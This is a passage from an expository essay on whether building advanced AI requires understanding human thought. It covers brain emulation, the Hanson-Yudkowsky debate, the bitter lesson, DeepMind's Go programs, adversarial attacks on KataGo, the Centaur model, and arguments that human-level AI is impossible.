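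| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Test whether computers can run a network of this size, with simplified neurons |

The mouse map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, although people have corrected only a small fraction of the tracing. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. The real cost today would be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

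For a human brain, recording activity may be a bigger obstacle than mapping. Researchers can spend years imaging a preserved brain, but they have to record activity from a living one, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that researchers will be able to record every neuron in a mammal in the foreseeable future. Without those recordings, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

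A learning system might supply some of that knowledge. In a 2024 project, researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted the worms' neural activity for about 14 seconds. The errors shrank with more data, and the researchers estimated from this trend that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. If this approach worked, the builders of an emulation could use a rule for neurons' behavior that no person had worked out.

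### Insight or accumulated detail?

Most people who want to build AI are not trying to copy a brain, and they disagree about how much they need to understand about intelligence. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky criticised AI researchers for trying to avoid having to understand how intelligence works.

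Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to understand intelligence in general, though not human intelligence in particular, just as aircraft builders had to know about lift but not everything about birds. He granted that this understanding was not strictly necessary, because copying a brain part by part, or evolving an AI, would work eventually, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. His practical objection was that researchers who lack insight are like alchemists, who memorised things to do with acid and had no good reason to expect gold. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier and they could tell what was possible. His safety objection was that builders who do not know how their AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good.

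Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and the only way to master them is to master the details. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small parts. He suspected that AI improves mostly by gaining content. In AI research, he saw endless variations on a few old architectures, in systems that had too little to work with.

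Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate video conferencing and linked documents. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools did not improve their users' brains.

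Yudkowsky argued from biology that fairly small changes in design can make a great difference to intelligence. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one person can. Hanson could answer that much of the difference comes from knowledge that people have built up and passed on over thousands of years. But chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire most of that knowledge, so something about the human brain must let people absorb it.

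Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much insight one project would need to take over the world. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness, for a total gain of 2²⁰, or about a million times. He thought even this was far too little. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in a reasonable time are separate questions.

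Yudkowsky listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as a brain and run the best available neural-network algorithms on it. He did not include this among the methods that would eventually work, but it is the one that most resembles how companies later built large language models. They used deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, and its success counts heavily against his practical objection. It does not answer the objection about safety, because a company can build a capable system and still be unable to predict what it will do.

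Hanson's view has done better in one respect, since language models gain much of their ability from an enormous amount of text. But he had also written favorably about Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, whereas language models acquire their content through a general training procedure. Finding that procedure may have required the kind of insight about architecture that Hanson thought rare. Its developers did not need a full explanation of what the trained network does, and Turing expected the teacher of his child machine to be in roughly the same position.

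## Did machine learning succeed by modelling human thought?

Companies built capable language models without a complete theory of how people think, but they might have relied on a partial one. For decades, many AI researchers tried to write their own understanding of thought into their programs. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued that this work held the field back in the long run.

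### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually do much better than methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this mainly to the falling price of computing. When compute is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and search and learning can use it.

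The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess complained that people do not play that way. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and deep learning later did much better with almost none of this built in. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but thought progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way.

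Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop trying to write them down and build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. Allen and Greaves had started from a similar observation but concluded that AI would have to wait for science to catch up.

Sutton chose his own examples, so they may make his case look stronger than it is. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from a computer-vision conference, which found that the field had strongly followed his principles. Researchers can follow a principle because it is fashionable, so the review is better evidence that they came to agree with Sutton than that he was right.

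The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still supply much of the intelligence, but in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image and so can recognise a cat wherever it appears. People designed this feature, and a network that had to learn it from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, collect the training images and label them.

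Brooks thought that machine learning lacked, among other things, knowledge about human vision. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not, because people know that stop signs are red and see a colour as roughly the same in different lighting. Brooks also objected that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that Moore's law was slowing down.

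Sutton and Brooks disagree less about human cognition than they first seem to. Most of what Brooks lists is engineering knowledge about images, networks and chips, which doesn't require knowing how people think. His argument matters more for the later steps of an intelligence explosion, because a self-improving system would have to do this design work too.

### Four programs, each with less human knowledge

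Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs and gave each one less human knowledge than the last. Together they come close to a controlled experiment on Sutton's claim. The series began with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from games they played themselves.

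The first program, AlphaGo, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The researchers trained it first on games between human experts and then by self-play, in which a program plays against itself.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Nothing yet: it learned from human games, and people had designed some of its inputs | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
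| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed inputs | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0, and the later AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Use of Go's symmetries, and most tuning for a particular game | Go: beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Chess: 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish. Shogi (Japanese chess): 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, within its search | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games |

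The 100–0 result is less informative than it looks, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made two cleaner comparisons in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In one, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-designed inputs. Master lost 89 games out of 100.

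The researchers also compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that they trained only to predict experts' moves. This network picked the expert's move about 60% of the time, more often than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it was also the stronger player. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting experts' moves.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then eventually played previously unknown variations more often. It also learned in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

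The same experiments also support Brooks. Silver and colleagues measured strength on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. Adopting a newer kind of network from image recognition added more than 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master was about 330 points. Human design therefore made a very large difference, though the design included no theory of how people play Go.

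AlphaGo Zero's designers still built in the rules, the shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection. That symmetry does not hold in chess, because pawns move only forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped it to make AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and trained a separate copy for each of three games with almost identical settings. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program with hand-designed rules for judging positions, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match conditions may have favoured AlphaZero, because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions.

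MuZero went further by learning to predict the consequences of its own moves. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) required MuZero's internal model of the game only to predict good moves, the likely winner and any points scored, not to resemble a board. MuZero still received the legal moves in the current position and the winner at the end of the game, so it is slightly too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that it learned without the rules.

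### How search and learning improve each other

A program that learns by self-play from random moves has no stronger player to learn from. It can still improve because it plays better when it searches ahead than it does without search, so it can learn from its own search.

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program then explores 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than *p*. The program chooses its move from π and carries on until the game ends with a result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

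(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the right winner, and the second when its probabilities match those from the search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A loses a large group of stones a few turns later, and uses 1,100 of its 1,600 continuations on B. The target for B is now 1,100 ÷ 1,600, or about 69%, and training moves the network towards it. In a similar position later on, the search explores B from the start and can look further ahead. Improving the network therefore improves the search, which in turn produces better targets for the network. AlphaGo Zero repeated this process over 4.9 million games in three days.

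The fixed rules of a game make this possible because they let the program work out the exact position after any sequence of moves, with very little computation, and identify the winner correctly however well the two sides play. A human judge would become unreliable once the program was better at the game than the judge. The rules therefore act as a verifier, which is any check that tells better outputs from worse. Test suites for software and proof checkers for mathematics can also serve as verifiers, but few verifiers are as reliable as the rules of Go and need as little computation.

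MuZero searches ahead using a learned model in place of some of the game's rules. In Go, it kept improving when the researchers let it search up to a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, searching beyond about 100 continuations brought no benefit. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model's predictions were less accurate in Atari. If so, searching for longer helps only to the extent that the program's model is accurate.

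### The strategy that beats superhuman programs

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could use KataGo's network when planning, and was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

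The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

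Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They first examined versions of KataGo whose training included examples of the trap. One of these never lost to the original attacker, but after a little more training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of the trap. They then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not use the same filters everywhere, but it was vulnerable to the same trap.

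Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Self-play is unlikely to expose a blind spot that both players share. The weakness is strong evidence that KataGo did not recreate human understanding of Go, because KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs learn easily. It is much weaker evidence that human understanding is necessary, since KataGo became stronger than any person without it. But a system that improves mainly by competing with itself could carry a serious weakness through many generations.

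### Language models and the record of human thought

AlphaGo Zero did better after DeepMind removed human games from its training, whereas large language models depend on a huge amount of human writing. Their training does not include a theory of memory, reasoning or belief.

But language models learn from writing that records a great deal of human thinking, including proofs, arguments, instructions and mistakes. A network can better predict the last line of a proof if it can follow the proof. Some people therefore say that a language model is a model of human cognition, which its makers obtained from data instead of psychology. If they mean that it does more than imitate people, they are right only if the network reaches its outputs the way people do.

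In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. It had learned that explanation from text but used a different method. One sum does not show how the model does everything else, but it shows that human-like answers can come from an unfamiliar process.

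### Does Centaur model the human mind?

Centaur provides a more direct test because it was fitted to human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and described each experiment in words. They made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on this collection, called Psych-101.

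Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also did better on people whose choices were not in its training data, and on some modified tasks, including one in which a player chooses between magic carpets and lamps to collect coins. After the extra training, the model's internal activity also matched recordings of human brain activity more closely.

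Centaur also beat the original Llama, so text alone had not made Llama as good a model of human choices as it could be. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the team next aimed to find out which patterns inside Centaur correspond to particular ways of deciding, so even Centaur's makers did not yet have the kind of theory that Allen and Greaves wanted.

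Critics doubt that predicting choices is the same as explaining them. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very unlike a person's. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It could also give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers compared people and Centaur to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time with entirely different workings.

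*Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly objects that a network like Llama can learn almost any pattern of behaviour, including patterns that people do not show. A theory of memory ought to explain why people can hold only about seven digits in mind. If a model could have learned a limit of 256 as easily as a limit of seven, its success at predicting choices does not explain the limit. The paper also questions the comparison between Centaur and people. In one task, participants respond to some signals and hold back for others, and a person would have to see about 135,000 choices before the test to be as prepared as Centaur.

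There is also a dispute about whether Centaur understands the tasks. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* altered Centaur's instructions to test whether it was following them or using superficial patterns in the data. People usually choose differently when they learn that the rules have changed, and a good model of them should too. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presented the results as a sign that Centaur may largely have memorised patterns.

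The critics seem right that Centaur is not a theory of cognition, though it may help psychologists find one. Psychologists can use it to find regularities in people's choices that existing theories miss, and then try to explain them. The order of events matters more to the question of what AI requires. Meta built Llama before Binz and colleagues used it to make Centaur, so Llama's abilities cannot have depended on Centaur's model of people.

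### What neuroscience and psychology contributed

AI researchers took important ideas from the study of brains and behaviour. Artificial neurons are the oldest example. Many modern ones add up their inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Silver and colleagues credit this rule to research on an electronic circuit inspired by the cortex. But networks learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each parameter contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent.

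Convolution has a clearer biological origin. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in particular places, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. In 1980, the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modelled on these cells, and later convolutional networks developed from it. Convolution was very useful, but Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program to professional level without a convolutional network, so it is not essential, at least in Go.

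In reward-prediction learning, a program learns from changes in its own predictions. If it estimates a 50% chance of winning and revises that to 80% one move later, it raises its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. An early version appeared in a draughts program in the 1950s. Sutton and Andrew Barto later developed the method, partly from psychologists' research on how animals learn to expect rewards. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond much like the method's error signal, so AI research also gave neuroscience a theory.

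Replay means storing past experience and learning from it again, as MuZero did with its most recent million board games. When rats rest, their brains repeat patterns of activity from earlier journeys, and DeepMind's researchers cited this kind of finding when they used replay in an earlier program for Atari games. But an engineer might reuse old data simply because new data is hard to get.

In each case, engineers took an idea that can be stated in a sentence or two and left out most of the biology. They kept the ideas that improved performance, whether or not brains work the same way. Good expected the builders of the first ultraintelligent machine to need some hints from the brain, and this history fits his view better than Allen and Greaves's insistence on understanding the foundations of human cognition. Neuroscience may still have saved AI researchers many years, and it might yet help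 with things people do better than machines, such as learning from few examples.

### Learning from experience

If language models learn by imitating people, human knowledge may limit what they can achieve. When David Silver's AlphaGo team introduced AlphaGo Zero, they noted that expert data can limit how well a system performs. In 2025, Silver and Sutton made the argument about AI in general in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

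Silver and Sutton argued that AI developers were running short of human data good enough to improve their strongest systems, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They wanted AI systems to act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate. Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by attempting proofs and testing each one with a proof checker.

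The leading language models of 2026 support part of this case. Their developers use reinforcement learning heavily, especially in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check the answer, and some of these models have solved problems that no person had solved. A system that could only repeat what people had already worked out would not do this. But the models first learn from a vast body of human text, so their successes do not show that experience can replace human data. None of the leading general-purpose systems is known to have learned without human data, as AlphaGo Zero did.

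A program may need to imitate human text at first to reach the point where some of its attempts succeed. In Go, a program that makes random moves still finishes its games, and one side always wins, so it can learn immediately. But a program that types random characters would almost never produce a valid proof or working software, and a verifier that rejects everything gives it no direction in which to improve. Outside mathematics and programming, the results that Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from are often slow to arrive and hard to interpret. For example, a patient's heart rate may fall for reasons unrelated to the advice she received.

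## Is there something in human thought that learning cannot reach?

Learning systems have advanced a great deal without a theory of human cognition, but they may still fall short of what people can do. If they never become able to do AI research, an intelligence explosion would have to start some other way. Some writers think learning must fall short, either because no mathematics can describe a mind or because learning human behaviour from data would take impossibly long. Others claim only that present systems lack something people have.

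### Can mathematics describe a mind?

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to people is impossible, not just difficult. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling what the human brain does.
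2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer intelligence at the human level is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematics can provide such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person, and a singularity is impossible too.

In a "complex" system, in the technical sense used here, the parts depend on one another, the whole never settles into equilibrium, and its behaviour changes with the context. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, and equations can capture how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith think all organisms are complex in this sense.

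Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest the argument mainly on a property called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because

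(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05.

But a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a typical player has about 50 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

Training a machine learning system finds parameters that give few errors on past examples. The system can be relied on to make similarly few errors on future examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human thought and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample of past behaviour can represent what comes next.

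The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because it is non-ergodic and yet one line of arithmetic describes it completely. They accept that the gamble does not generalise, and say that real complex systems also lack recurrent patterns. Their argument depends on this further claim, which seems too strong. Human behaviour has many regularities, and they grant that language models capture most of syntax. Neither a learning system nor a person is guaranteed to cope with a changed world.

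They also answer two common replies. One appeals to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. They correctly point out that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only to a fixed function.

The other reply is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physics. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. But an emulation might not need them, since the fly model worked without that much detail. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, and could not forecast an open environment. But AI does not seem to need more than that, because a machine that did only what one particular person might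 have done would already be human-level AI.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the argument confuses two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system, and that such a model is logically impossible. The conclusion needs the logical claim, but the book mostly supports the claim about current knowledge, in phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model".

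Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable impossibility proof. When they consider future mathematics, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton might have been just as pessimistic about understanding physics.

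Rapaport also rejects the premise that AI has to emulate the brain. He separates emulation, which follows the same steps as the original, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Human ability covers a wide range, and he doubts that AI needs a perfect model to get somewhere within it, which is all it has to do. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. People act on partial models all the time, and Rapaport suspects that they have to, since anyone who tried to account for everything would be unable to act.

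This is the most convincing part of his critique, and the example of evolution strengthens it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they say that brains respond well to unfamiliar situations without preparation. So at least one kind of physical system can do what they think computers cannot, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of anything. They deny that an automatic search could produce an adequate model in a computer, even one that nobody can read, but they give no proof, and this is the point in dispute.

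Landgrebe and Smith distrust the test results that might settle the matter. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Some of the answers had also appeared in models' training data. Landgrebe and Smith concede that these flaws do not prove their thesis, since a bad test cannot show that an ability is absent. But they predict that machines will be unable to cope with tests if examiners keep the material out of the training data and constantly renew it.

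### Could a machine learn human behaviour in time?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They claim to prove that learning it from data is nevertheless intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. At size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and buying a faster computer hardly helps.

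"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has data free of errors and biases. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The paper calls her task AI-by-Learning.

Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does what a person might do more often than chance:

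probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n* as situations get longer.

Suppose that there are 1,000 possible behaviours and that people might show any of 10 in a given situation. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if she cannot meet such a low standard with perfect data, real engineers cannot hope to build anything close to a human mind.

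The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides a source of examples, each consisting of a string of digits and a label, 0 or 1. She promises that either some efficient program within a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, on the standard assumption that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

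1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 50%.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, it cannot have found one.
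5. The best program's score therefore gives the answer quickly. Hirahara proved that nothing can do this, so the fast method does not exist.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues treats arbitrary labels as human behaviour. The proof requires a method that works on any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, but Ingenia only needs one that works on people, whose behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Some sources are unlearnable, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. But van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is like that.

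Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. Every step works as well as before. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

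Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including one that scrambles its input. Guerzhoy doubts that people do this in practice, since they can keep so little in mind at once. If they write down the intermediate steps and the training data includes them, learning may become much easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as a secret key for encrypting messages, the learner is certain to fail, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that.

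A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks have a bias that suits images. Another method might have a bias that suits human behaviour and almost nothing else. Guerzhoy does not claim that anyone will find such a method, and says that nobody has proved the opposite of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion either. Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists, since they learn to behave like people within a few years. But their bias came from evolution, and engineers may not find an equivalent soon.

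Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The theorem is about learning from arbitrary data, and calling its examples situations and behaviours does not make it a theorem about people.

Even if the proof applied to people, it would not rule out AI that is capable without being human-like. AlphaGo Zero, for example, outplayed a network trained to imitate experts. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does what a person might do, so an AI system that found a better way to train neural networks would fail the test in that situation if no human would have tried that method.

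Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers human-level AI and separate abilities such as language and reasoning, but the formal problem does not measure how good a behaviour is. If *B*ₛ meant the correct answers instead of the human ones, the proof would show only that no method can learn everything, a limit that also applies to people.

The result is less important because AI does not have to imitate people closely before it can surpass them. A language model only has to imitate people well enough for some of its attempts to pass a verifier, and its later gains need not make it more like a person.

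Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI will look human in casual tests but very unlike a person in careful ones. Centaur, with its inhuman memory for digits, fits this prediction. But we would expect much the same from any system that learned differently from people, whether or not learning to be human-like is intractable.

### Learning from few examples

A child gets by on far fewer words than a language model. By the age of 13, she has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that comes to

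15 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words,

or about 110,000 times as many. At the child's rate, hearing them all would take nearly one and a half million years.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, while the child learns a language or two. She also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, and she can see. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has often pointed out how much information arrives through the eyes. He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

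16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes.

Llama's training text is about 60 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token. By this count, the child has had more data than the model. But much of what she sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the gap comes from how companies choose to train models. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on 100 million words or fewer. The organisers reported that the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These were tests of language, however, and a model trained on so little text learns much less about everything else.

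A large model can also learn quickly after training. If a user explains an invented word and gives two or three examples, the model can usually start using it correctly. The original training is slow, but it happens once, and companies can then run as many copies as they can afford. Learning inefficiently from text is therefore no obstacle to the first step where data is plentiful. It is a much bigger problem where each example comes from an expensive experiment. This is true of some AI research, since a single large training run can cost many millions of dollars.

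### Learning on the job

People keep learning throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release. Whatever it works out in one conversation is gone by the next unless some software saves it. Continuing the training is risky because a neural network tends to overwrite what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Psychologists described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the 1980s.

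Developers have found ways around it. A model can write notes to itself and read them later, search stored documents, or process a very long text at once. None of these is quite the same as acquiring a skill. For example, someone who had only her notes from a year of piano lessons would not be able to play.

An intelligence explosion may not need a single system that keeps learning. Each new machine in Good's argument could learn from everything its predecessors recorded. AI companies already work somewhat like this when they train a new model every few months. But research depends partly on judgement that builds up over a long project, and people might need to supply that judgement if a system could not develop it.

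### Models of the physical world

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, thinks language models lack something more basic. He argues that they predict text without truly understanding the world, so making them larger will not by itself lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He also warns that the industry's emphasis on these models may stall the development of genuinely intelligent systems, according to a summary by NYU (2026), where he is a professor. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that the models are useful, but answered "Absolutely no" on whether they would reach human-level intelligence. He still held this view in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

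LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he explained that a system can use such a model to plan. A robot might compare the likely results of pushing a cup and lifting it, then choose the action that does not spill the coffee. LeCun wants these systems to learn from video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text. He has a commercial interest in being right, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build such systems. Gamble's investment fund also owns part of the company.

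Text prediction and world models are not strict alternatives, because learning to predict text can produce at least a simple world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of which pieces were where, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. Othello is, however, far simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

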